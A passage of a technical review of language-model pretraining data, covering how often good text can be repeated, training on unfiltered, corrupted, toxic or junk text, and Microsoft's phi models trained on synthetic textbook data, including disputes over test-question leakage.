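| Coherent pages | 100 billion | 1.0 | 36.48 |
| Messmer and colleagues' filter | 35 billion | 2.9 | 37.28 |
| Strictest selection | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.24 |
| Another team's filter, Aleph Alpha's "high" set | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.14 |

The strictest selection beat the random pages by 4.9 points and the coherent pages, which are the more realistic alternative, by 2.8. Part of its lead may come from how the text was split into tokens. Each dataset had its own tokenizer, and 100 billion tokens of the strictest selection covered about 13% more words than the same number of tokens of random pages.

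The last row shows that repetition can't make up for a poor filter. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute the result to the weaker models that Aleph Alpha used to score pages. The strictest selection still performed best after seven epochs, which is useful for languages with only tens of billions of tokens of good text.

### Tokens per parameter

These German models saw about 286 tokens per parameter, a ratio at which repetition does relatively little harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how the value of repeats changes with this ratio. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs, and found the number of fresh tokens, U_eq, that would have given each model the same loss. If the model trained on D tokens in total, of which U were unique, the average value of a repeated token is

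$$\eta=\frac{U_{\text{eq}}-U}{D-U}$$

A value of 1 means that repeats are as good as fresh text, and 0 means that they are worthless. In a second epoch, η was between 0.87 and 1.02 at every ratio tested. With more epochs it fell, and it reached one half after about

$$R_c\approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

epochs in total. That is four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. The earlier rule of four epochs was therefore a fair description of compute-optimal training, but too cautious for small models that developers train for a long time.

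Chai and Xiong can also explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. With a fixed supply of a billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the supply grew in proportion to the model, the best number for web text stayed near 4 at every size. Larger models therefore overfit sooner only when they have less unique text per parameter. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches a compatible result from the mathematics of linear regression and from language-model runs.

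The timing of repeats also matters. Repeating each portion of the data many times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Under Chai and Xiong's fitted formula, using four ordinary epochs instead of fresh text raises the loss by only about 0.01 at about 20 tokens per parameter.

### Regularisation and ensembles

Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their limits are probably too low for a well-tuned run. Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times the usual weight decay cut their overfitting coefficient, P, by about 70%. The stronger setting made single-epoch training slightly worse and helped only when a run had enough compute to repeat its data heavily. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP, it lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

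Kim and colleagues asked how far this approach could go with unlimited compute. They limited the data to 200 million tokens of DCLM text but not the number of parameters or epochs. With ordinary weight decay, adding parameters or epochs eventually raised the loss, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. With weight decay about 30 times as strong, loss kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with a best loss of 3.75 under ordinary weight decay.

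They lowered the limit further with ensembles, averaging the predictions of models trained separately on the same text. They estimated that the limit would fall to 3.17 as the number and size of the models increased indefinitely. The ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that, though the estimate relies on one fitted curve built on another. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to using the ordinary recipe with 3.75 times as much text. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that averaging models delays the point at which further epochs start to hurt performance.

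Much of the apparent limit on performance with a 200-million-token dataset therefore came from the training recipe. Kim and colleagues varied the quantity of text but not its quality, so their results don't settle whether to prefer good text or more text. Their fitted curves suggest that larger datasets would benefit by a similar factor, which means the same techniques should also improve a model trained on more, weaker text.

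In a further experiment, Kim's team continued training Llama 3.2 3B, an existing model from Meta, on mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight models that repeated 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The ensemble's lead may partly come from the batch size, the amount of text processed between adjustments to the parameters, which the team reduced only for the small dataset. That change alone raised the small dataset's score from 30.6% to 34.5%. The ensemble also takes eight times as much compute to run as a single model. In a separate test, one small model trained on text that an ensemble had generated kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

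### Differences between kinds of text

Developers who repeat data usually repeat only scarce material, such as mathematics, in a mix that consists mostly of fresh web pages. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text. The experiments used more than 100 training tokens per parameter and went through each scarce set one to seven times.

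Loss on new mathematical text was lowest when the model trained on the mathematics about five times. The best number of passes was lower for the other three kinds of text. It rose slightly with model size and hardly depended on whether the scarce text, counted once, made up 2.5% or 10% of the run. The strongest predictor of the best number was the loss itself, with a correlation of −0.94, so text that was easier to predict could be repeated more times.

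This is hard to reconcile with Chai and Xiong's results. They found that more predictable text can be repeated fewer times before performance suffers, and that performance deteriorated fastest on program code, the most predictable source they tested. Chai and Xiong trained each model on a single source, while Li's models also saw plenty of fresh web text, which may have limited overfitting. Li's correlation also rests on only four kinds of text. For now, predictability is therefore a poor guide to how often a source can be repeated, and a developer would do better to test each source directly.

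Continued pretraining, in which developers update a finished model with new text, may need less data altogether. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six models with recent pages from FineWeb-Edu. The 6 billion tokens with the highest educational scores worked as well as 40 billion chosen with a slightly lower cutoff. The researchers conclude that quality matters more than quantity, but performance levelled off within the first third of training, so the models may have gained little from more text of any quality. Both sets had also passed an educational filter, so the difference in quality was small.

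### Why small trials favour scarce text too much

Developers usually choose a data mix by running small trials, but these can be misleading when the full run repeats data. Suppose a full run would show the model a scarce dataset 16 times. A trial with the same mix and a sixteenth of the tokens shows it only once, so the trial measures the benefit of good text without the harm from repeating it.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured the resulting error by mixing FineWeb with WikiText, a collection of 117 million tokens from Wikipedia's best articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share of FineWeb estimated from a trial of this size was off by 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they shrank WikiText by the same factor as the run, so that the trial repeated it as often as the full run would, the error fell to 0.10.

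The correction was less reliable for very small models. At 30 million parameters, it increased the error from 0.25 to 0.55. Extrapolating from several uncorrected trials of different lengths also worked, but the most accurate version used four trials and 94% as many tokens as the full run.

The same bias may affect rankings of filters, because DCLM's entrants never have to repeat a document. To rank filters for longer runs, the benchmark's pool would have to be small enough that a strict filter forced as much repetition as it would in those runs.

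### What decides the trade

Training for another epoch on good text is better than using new, weaker text as long as it improves the model more than the same number of weaker tokens would. If a new good token is worth two weaker ones, repeating is no longer better once the next repeated token is worth less than half a new good one. That point comes before the limit R_c, because R_c is based on the average value of all repeats, and the latest repeats are worth less than the average.

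With more tokens per parameter, repetition does less harm, but the number of epochs needed grows much faster than the number a model can tolerate. In the trillion-parameter example, 5.3 epochs of DCLM-Baseline is close to Chai and Xiong's limit of 5.5 for that ratio. At Olmo 3's ratio, the limit rises to about 9, but the run needs 45 epochs. To stay within the limit, the developer would need a dataset of about 18 trillion tokens, slightly more than Atlantic-CC contains, and would therefore need a looser filter or a better extraction method. These figures are extrapolated from models with less than a thousandth as many parameters, and they ignore the duplicates already in DCLM-Baseline. Stronger weight decay would raise the limits, but nobody has published a measurement of how much at this scale.

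The value of weaker text also depends on which abilities the developer wants. Models trained on FineWeb scored higher on HellaSwag and PIQA than models trained on its educational subset, even when neither dataset was repeated. A developer who cared most about the abilities those benchmarks test would therefore have no reason to repeat the educational pages.

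## Scaling studies of unfiltered and deliberately corrupted text

A developer who runs short of good text can loosen the filter or remove it entirely. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested training on unfiltered text and concluded that with enough compute "the best data filter is no data filter". This conclusion goes against most current practice, and it depends on conditions that other experiments with junk text help to identify.

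### The lowest loss a fixed pool allows

Most comparisons of filters fix the training budget. Mohri and colleagues fixed the amount of raw crawl instead and looked for the lowest loss anyone could get out of it at any cost. For a dataset S, a model with N parameters and a run of T tokens (counting repeats), they estimated

$$L^{*}(S)=\min_{N,\,T}\,L(S,N,T)$$

They approached the minimum loss by training models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters for longer and longer runs, until the loss levelled off or they ran out of compute.

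The raw text came from DCLM's unfiltered 240-trillion-token pool. Software had extracted the text from each page, but nobody had removed spam or text in foreign languages. The main experiment applied five filters from the DCLM pipeline to a random sample of about 670 million tokens.

| Filter | What it requires | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | A classifier recognises the page as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
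| Repetition | Few repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Stop words | At least two common words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb's rules, duplicate removal and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

The target was the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia (a collection of machine-written text). All three are much cleaner than the pool, so the pool had no advantage from resembling them.

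Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the whole pool than on any of the five filtered sets, and the larger the model, the earlier this happened. The best loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the whole pool, and larger models would probably have lowered it further. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on the whole pool showed no sign of catching up with those trained on the four more loosely filtered sets, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 epochs. The whole pool was the worst choice for small compute budgets and the best for large ones. Results on three easy question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

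The English filter removes 72% of the pool, so most of the winning models' training text was in other languages or too unusual for the classifier to recognise as English. Yet these models were better at predicting English. They may have learned something from the other languages, or the classifier may discard useful English, but the experiment doesn't show which.

### Random strings and shuffled documents

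Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added two kinds of junk to the pool. The first was random words from an invented vocabulary of 10,000 strings, each three to eight letters long. The second was real web pages from outside the sample, with the words of each page in random order. They kept all the original text, so the junk took up training time but didn't replace any data. The most extreme mix had eight shuffled tokens for every original one.

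Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the 15-million-parameter model in every amount tested. At 330 million parameters, the strings did little lasting harm, and the shuffled pages helped. After about 11 billion tokens, or 16 epochs of the original pool, every mixture with shuffled pages had overtaken the pool alone, except the one with eight times as much junk, whose loss was still falling.

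A shuffled page still shows which words occur together. If "France" and "Paris" often appear on the same pages, a model can learn that they are connected without seeing a sentence about them. By the sixteenth epoch the model has little left to learn from the original text, so even this weak signal from new pages is useful. Adding a small amount of random strings also lowered the loss slightly. Random strings carry no information about English, so the most likely reason is that they limited overfitting.

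The model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage on the first token of a document, because no earlier text shows whether the page is shuffled. After a few words, the model can detect shuffling and keep what it learned from shuffled pages from affecting its predictions for normal ones.

### Scarcity as a rival explanation

The DCLM-Baseline result in the main experiment is weak evidence about DCLM's filter. Only 14 million tokens passed the filter, so a run of 11 billion tokens repeats them nearly 800 times, and any dataset that small would do worse than the unfiltered data. Mohri and colleagues therefore also trained on 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, an amount that would require filtering a pool of nearly 5 billion tokens. The unfiltered 670 million tokens still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

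Scarcity also explains the main result, because the filtered sets lose when they run out first and have to be repeated. Goyal and colleagues had seen the same reversal with captioned images, and Fang and colleagues had expected it for text but never trained long enough to reach it. The outcome therefore depends on how well the training recipe copes with repetition. Mohri's team tuned weight decay between 0.1 and 0.5. Kim and colleagues, working with 200 million tokens, got their best results with about 30 times the ordinary setting, which is well above that range if the ordinary setting is 0.1. Stronger regularisation would probably help the filtered sets most, since they repeat most, and could delay the reversal or prevent it in some cases.

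### The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP

To find out when the result might matter in practice, the team compared training on the whole pool with training on only the text that passed RefinedWeb's rules, using samples of up to 10 billion tokens. For each model size, they recorded how long a model had to train on the whole pool to beat the best result from the filtered text. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one epoch with a pool of 670 million tokens, three with 2 billion and ten with 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model beat the filtered result with the smallest pool but never with the largest. A larger pool therefore needs a larger model as well as longer training to beat filtering.

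They extrapolated this pattern to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four epochs. Both put the crossover near 10³⁰ FLOP, but with very different designs. By the usual formula for compute, the first means a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained on all of Common Crawl some 42 times, and the second means about 170 trillion parameters and four passes.

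The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure that Mohri's team used. The crossover would take 2,000 times as much, or 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (range four to six). At that pace, a run of this size would come four to six years after Grok 4's release in 2025. Mohri and colleagues cite a slower forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

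The estimate extrapolates far beyond the tested pools, which differ in size by a factor of 15, to a full pool 24,000 times larger than the largest of them. The 1-billion-parameter model's crossover on 10 billion tokens took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a billionth of the predicted figure. The fitted lines are almost perfectly straight, but each has only one point per model size, and some of those points are extrapolated from runs that stopped before the crossover. A sample of one token in 360,000 also contains very few duplicates, while the full archive contains many. The estimate is best read as a sign that the crossover lies well beyond current compute budgets.

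RefinedWeb's rules may also be the wrong baseline by then. Liang's Generative Curation extracted over ten times as much usable text from the same pages as DCLM did, and a better filter that discards less usable text would push the crossover further out. The estimate doesn't cover a very light filter either, such as one that removes only duplicates.

The experiments omitted some common features of current training. All the models were dense, meaning that every parameter works on every token, while many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. None of the runs weighted its sources, saved the best text for the end of training, or used synthetic data. Mohri's team think the effect of synthetic data could depend on why poor text helps. If poor text helps because it contains information, synthetic text would only postpone the crossover, but if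 it helps mainly by limiting overfitting, synthetic text might limit it better.

Post-training is also untested. The nearest evidence is *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of training AI agents on demonstrations by a stronger model. Discarding failed demonstrations had mixed effects on accuracy, so filtering doesn't always help there either.

### Why a larger model can tolerate junk

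Mohri and colleagues explain the role of size with a model simple enough to solve. It predicts a list of numbers y from another list x by multiplying x by a matrix M. The matrix has a limited rank r, which is the number of independent input-output patterns it can hold, so r plays the part of model size. The data comes from several tasks, each with a one-pattern rule of its own. The tasks' inputs never overlap, so an input always reveals which task it belongs to. The lowest achievable loss is

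$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}(M)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-Mx\rVert^{2}=\text{noise}+\sum_{j>r}\sigma_j^{2}$$

Here σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure how strongly each pattern shows up in the whole dataset, from strongest to weakest. A model of rank r learns the r strongest patterns, and the ones it doesn't learn add to its error.

Suppose that two junk tasks each make up 40% of the data and a useful task makes up 20%, and that the three rules are equally strong and have unrelated outputs. Each σ² is then proportional to the task's share of the data. A model of rank 2 learns both junk tasks but not the useful one, so removing the junk would let it learn the useful task. A model of rank 3 learns all three tasks, so removing the junk would not help.

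This fits the finding that small models need filtered data and large ones don't. But the theoretical model assumes unlimited data, so it can't explain why the unfiltered pool outperforms filtered data only after long training. It also predicts that the two will perform equally well for large models, whereas the unfiltered pool did better. That advantage must come from something the theoretical model leaves out, either useful information in the discarded pages or protection against overfitting.

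### Irrelevant text and wrong text

The proof holds only if the right rule M₁ and the wrong rule M₂ apply to different inputs. If they apply to the same inputs, and the right rule accounts for a share p of the data, the best single matrix is pM₁ + (1 − p)M₂. Its squared error on the right rule is (1 − p)² times that of the wrong rule, or 1% of the wrong rule's error if a tenth of the data is wrong and 25% if half is. A higher rank doesn't reduce this error. Mohri and colleagues give the example of a model that will learn, whatever its size, that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it reads this often enough.

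This distinction reconciles their result with the proof by Wang and colleagues that selection can improve the endpoint when the training text differs from the target. Mohri's pool differs a great deal from its target, yet every filter did worse than no filtering. Most of the difference was irrelevant text, which a large model can separate from relevant text but the single-plane classifier in Wang's proof cannot. Wang's team also let the data grow without bound, so discarding examples still left unlimited data. With a fixed pool, filtering reduces the amount of distinct text the model trains on.

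When some of the text is wrong, the value of a filter depends on whether it removes more wrong text than right text. Mohri's team assume that a large, well-trained model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training text. If a share p of that text supports the right answer, the filter reduces the loss on that question by

$$G=-\ln\left[\,p+(1-p)\,\rho\,\right]$$

where ρ is the fraction of wrong text the filter keeps divided by the fraction of right text it keeps. If half the text is wrong and ρ is one half, the gain is 0.29. If only 7% is wrong, the same filter gains 0.04, and a perfect filter could gain only 0.07. If ρ is 1, the gain is zero. Gururangan and colleagues found that a filter like GPT-3's gave reliable and unreliable news outlets about the same scores, so its ρ for news is probably close to 1. A very strict filter can even do harm, by removing nearly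 every page that has the right answer.

It therefore matters how much of the web is wrong in this sense, but there is little evidence on it. The team searched Common Crawl for pages about questions in four MMLU subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most pages did neither. Of the rest, 6% to 8% contradicted the correct answer in astronomy, college biology and medical genetics, and none did in world religions. The team chose subjects with rare keywords to make the search practical, so the sample probably underrepresents popular myths, where wrong pages are more common. Deliberate poisoning, in which someone plants text to change a model's behaviour, belongs with wrong text because its author can make it look like ordinary writing.

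### True but useless text

Some junk text looks exactly like useful text but doesn't contradict it. Allen-Zhu and Li studied this case in a 2024 part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, using invented biographies so that they could count how many bits of factual information a model had stored. Without junk in the training data, a model trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and one trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1.

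They then filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the model could learn almost nothing about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, this junk reduced the useful knowledge stored by a factor of up to 20. More training recovered most of the loss. After 300 exposures, the model stored a third as much as in a clean run with 100 exposures, and after 1,000 exposures it stored about three quarters as much. But a clean run with 1,000 exposures stores twice as much as one with 100, so at 1,000 exposures the junk still reduced stored knowledge by a factor of about 2.6.

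Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm. The model presumably learned those few biographies quickly and then had nothing more to learn from them. Repetitive boilerplate on the web may therefore damage a model's knowledge less than large amounts of unique trivia, such as product serial numbers, though it still wastes compute.

Labeling the useful text removed most of the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, with no explanation of what it meant. The loss of knowledge at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and at 300 exposures the model matched the 100-exposure run on clean data. They suggest that developers could get the same effect by starting each web page with its domain name, since a model can learn which sites are rich in facts. The style and subject of real pages already help a model separate useful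 text from junk, so the factor of 20 is probably close to a worst case.

### A quality term in the scaling law

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, tried to put the effect of corruption into a formula. They added a quality score Q, between 0 and 1, to the data term of the scaling law:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}\,Q^{\gamma}}$$

Q is the fraction of documents left intact. Subramanyam's team corrupted the rest by replacing half of the tokens in each with random ones. These documents took the place of clean ones, whereas Mohri's team added junk to the clean data. For language modelling, Subramanyam's team trained 63 small models on C4, with three repetitions for each combination of three dataset sizes and seven quality levels. They also ran parallel experiments on English-to-German translation, where they corrupted the data by blanking out tokens.

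The fitted γ was 0.40 for language modelling and 0.17 for translation. In this formula, D tokens of quality Q are equivalent to D × Q^(γ/b) clean tokens, so the effective amount of data falls more slowly than its quality only if γ is less than b. Subramanyam and colleagues instead take values of γ below 1 as evidence that models are robust in this way. The translation results support their interpretation, since γ/b is about 0.7 and half-corrupted data is worth 62% of the same amount of clean data. For language modelling, b is also 0.40, so the ratio is almost exactly 1 and half-corrupted data is worth half as much as clean data, as if the corrupted documents were missing.

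The individual results show where the formula starts to fail. The table averages the three repetitions for language modelling.

| Training tokens | Loss, all clean | Loss, half the documents corrupted | Measured increase | Increase by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.70 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.95 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.67 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

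The damage shrinks as the data grows, but at 10 billion tokens it is nearly twice what the formula gives. The model has only about 100 million parameters, so by then its size limits it more than its data does. If junk also uses up capacity, as in the matrix model, it should also raise the A term, which the formula leaves unchanged. Mohri's smallest models, which never recovered from junk, fit this explanation. Subramanyam's team trained only one model size per task, so their data can't confirm it.

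### Rankings of datasets that change with scale

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, fitted a full, separate scaling law to each of 23 datasets. They made all 23 from one large collection of English web pages, 14 by filtering and nine by having a language model rewrite the text. They trained more than 2,000 models, none on repeated data, so data scarcity did not affect the results.

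Every constant in the scaling law changed with the dataset, including the exponents. Stricter filtering didn't improve them consistently. Removing pages with offensive language raised one exponent, and the next filter in the sequence lowered it. Because the curves have different slopes, they often cross, so the dataset with the lowest loss in small runs can lose that lead in large ones. The ranking of datasets also depended on whether compute, model size or data was limited, and on the test text. For the filtered datasets, rankings by any one constant agreed only moderately between test sets, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.46.

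The exponents also determine how to spend a larger budget. Minimising the loss for a fixed amount of compute C gives

$$N_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{\,b/(a+b)},\qquad D_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{\,a/(a+b)}$$

For the starting collection, which had passed only a basic check for fluent text, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.477. With 100 times the compute, the best model would be 9 times as large and trained on 11 times as much text. After offensive pages were removed, the exponent was 0.299, so the best model would be only 4 times as large and trained on 25 times as much text. At the scale of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, the best number of tokens per parameter differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182.

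These large factors need caution because the filtered runs used at most 40 billion tokens, whereas Llama 3.1 used 15.6 trillion. The fitted floors for the main filtered datasets are also between 0.05 and 0.50, far below the 1.7 to 1.8 of the Chinchilla fits. Floors that low would make English text more predictable than it is. Ardalani and colleagues discuss the problem in an appendix and try more stable fitting methods, but their main results use the simpler method. The same curves imply that removing exact duplicates, which discards 17% of the text, reduces the compute needed by a factor of 100. That is hard to believe given Fang's experiment, in which removing all duplicates before sampling made the model worse. The crossing of the curves is more credible than any of the distances between them, and is a good reason not to choose a filter from small runs alone.

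### Toxic text

Developers also filter out text they don't want a model to imitate, even if it is relevant and contains nothing false. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 (about 20 billion tokens) plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a loosely moderated anonymous forum. The posts made up as much as 25% of the text. The researchers then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on a test called ToxiGen.

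| Method of reducing toxicity | C4 only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Li and colleagues found that models trained with 4chan posts were more toxic than models trained without them, but less toxic once both were steered, meaning that their internal activity was shifted away from a direction that corresponds to toxicity. Simple classifiers could also read toxicity from a model's activity more accurately when its training had included 4chan. Their explanation is that a model with few toxic examples represents the concept poorly and mixes it up with others, so there is no clean direction to suppress.

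Weak steering gives the fairest comparison because it left the two models almost equally good at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering damaged the model trained on 4chan more, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the other model. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training text was toxic, and the benefit shrank above that share. This evidence comes from one small model and one extreme source, so the percentage won't carry over to other settings. It still shows that a filter can seem helpful when tested on the base model but harmful after post-training.

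### Continued training on junk posts

The experiments so far mixed junk text into the main training run. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) instead took four models that had already been through post-training, continued pretraining them on Twitter posts, and then repeated a short round of instruction training. They defined junk in two ways. The first definition classed short, very popular posts as junk and used long posts with no likes or replies as controls. The second used a language model to sort posts by content, separating clickbait and exaggerated claims from better writing.

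Before this training, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 77.2% on ARC-Challenge when it reasoned step by step. It scored 72.1% after training on long, unpopular posts (the control) and 57.2% after training on short, popular ones (the junk). Its average on a test of long documents fell from 93.9 to 89.7 after the control posts and to 71 after the junk. Its most common reasoning error was skipping steps. More instruction training and more clean text restored only some of the lost ability.

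Part of the damage probably comes from the posts' short length. Training a model on over a million tokens of very short posts also trains it to stop early, which would hurt both long reasoning and work with long documents. But Xing and colleagues found that popularity predicted the damage better than length did. The training data didn't include the number of likes, so the text of popular posts must differ in some way from that of other posts.

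When junk meant short, popular posts, the reasoning score fell steadily as the share of junk rose, from 71.2% with 20% junk to 69.3% with half and 64.1% with 80%. A modest amount of decent text did protect the model's reasoning when the junk was clickbait. A model whose posts were 80% clickbait scored 77.6%, slightly above the control's 76.6%, and only pure clickbait lowered the score, to 67.7%. Safety was more fragile, since even the control posts made the model more likely to follow harmful instructions. All these models ended their pretraining on social media posts, unlike models whose developers save their best text for last.

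## Models trained on textbook-style and machine-rewritten text

Filtering only selects from pages that people have already written. A developer can also have a language model write training text, which lets the developer decide what each page explains and how clearly. Microsoft's phi models are the best-known product of this approach and the main evidence for carefully made data, because they matched much larger models on many tests. Critics have disputed those scores since the series began.

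### Phi-1 and its exercises

The approach began with TinyStories (Eldan and Li, 2023), which showed that very small models could learn coherent English from simple stories written by a large model. Each prompt included a random set of words that the large model had to use, so that the stories would not sound alike.

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to Python programming in *Textbooks Are All You Need*. They pretrained phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 6 billion tokens of code and programming answers from the web and less than a billion tokens of textbooks written by GPT-3.5. A classifier trained on GPT-4's ratings of educational value selected the web text. After about eight passes over this data, the team trained the model further on 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions, also written by GPT-3.5.

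Phi-1 solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter model whose training took more than 200 times as much compute, solved 33.6%, and Google's PaLM-Coder, with 540 billion parameters, solved 35.9%. GPT-4 solved 67%.

Results for a smaller version, with 350 million parameters, show which data made the difference.

| Training text | HumanEval score |
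|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.2% |
| Filtered code | 17.7% |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20.1% |
| Filtered code and textbooks, then exercises | 45% |

The model trained on unfiltered code had stopped improving after about 200 billion tokens, so at this size filtering improved the final performance as well as saving training time. But the textbooks the paper is named after added only 2.4 points, while the exercises added about 25. In each exercise, the model completes a function from a description, which is also the format of HumanEval. Phi-1 is therefore strong evidence that training on text similar to the target task helps, and weaker evidence that textbooks do.

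### The leakage dispute

Many researchers suspected that test questions had leaked into the phi training data. Gunasekar's team found no real copies of HumanEval problems among the exercises. They then deleted up to 40% of the exercises, including some only vaguely similar to a test problem, and retrained the model. Its score fell to 45.1%, still above the 41.5% that StarCoder reached with a better prompt.

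The detailed figures are less favourable. The table splits the HumanEval problems into those with and without a match among the original exercises, using the loosest definition of a match.

| Model | 116 problems with a match | 48 problems without |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 59.5% | 29.2% |
| Phi-1, retrained without the matching exercises | 52.6% | 27.1% |
| StarCoder with a better prompt | 45.7% | 31.2% |

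Phi-1's entire lead over StarCoder came from problems that matched exercises in its training data. Near-copies explain only part of that lead, because a version of phi-1 retrained without the matching exercises still beat StarCoder on those problems by 7 points. The problems are probably of common types, for which any large set of exercises is good preparation.

Gunasekar and colleagues also wrote 50 unusual new problems and had GPT-4 grade the answers, with partial credit. They describe phi-1's score as significantly higher than StarCoder's, but the scores were 52% and 51%. Most of the models scored 6 to 17 points higher on these problems than on HumanEval. The two models trained on the exercises gained a point or less, which suggests that the exercises raised their HumanEval scores more than their general programming ability.

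The usual check for test questions in training data looks for shared runs of words, so it misses reworded questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reworded questions from GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, until the check found nothing. Training Llama 2 13B on the reworded questions raised its score from 28.7% to 95.3%. A language model can also reword test questions without anyone intending it. In a set of programming tasks written by GPT-3.5, the team found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval. Two collections of human-written code and text overlapped with 8% to 18% of the same test, so the risk isn't limited to synthetic data.

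The best independent evidence comes from Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems that matched GSM8K in difficulty. Almost every phi and Mistral model did worse on the new problems than on GSM8K. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6 points, which suggests that GSM8K had overstated its ability. But it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

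For phi-4, released in December 2024, Microsoft improved its checks for leaked test questions in the training data. It also tested the model on the American AMC mathematics contests of November 2024, which could not have leaked because they took place after the team had finished collecting data. Phi-4 scored higher on these contests than models of similar size and some much larger ones.

### The return of web text

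After phi-1, Microsoft extended its approach from programming to general knowledge and reasoning. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) compares three versions of the 1.3-billion-parameter phi-1.5. The version trained only on filtered web text scored 17.2% on HumanEval, and the one trained without web text scored 34.1%. The version trained on both kinds of data scored highest, at 41.4%.

Phi-3's training used mostly filtered web text in its first, longer phase, then mostly synthetic text. While planning its successor, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues tested whether they could drop web pages altogether (*Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024). They trained 13-billion-parameter models on synthetic text alone, going over each source more than 20 times. The table gives the change in score relative to the 14-billion-parameter phi-3.

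| Training text | MMLU | MATH (competition problems) | HumanEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | +0.8 | +4.9 | +12.1 | −14.8 |
| Synthetic and rewritten web pages | +0.3 | +8.1 | +13.3 | −7.7 |

The models improved at mathematics and programming, but they recalled far fewer facts and made up more. Adding rewritten web pages halved the drop in TriviaQA scores, presumably because the rewriting preserved the pages' facts. Because of these results, the team put ordinary web text back into the training data.

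The final model has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens.

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Books, papers and other acquired text | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

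Phi-4 made nearly 14 passes over its synthetic text, which is a lot but close to the limit of about 13 that Chai and Xiong's formula gives for a model trained on about 700 tokens per parameter. In Microsoft's own trials, 12 passes over the synthetic text led to better MMLU scores than four passes plus enough fresh web text to make up the difference.

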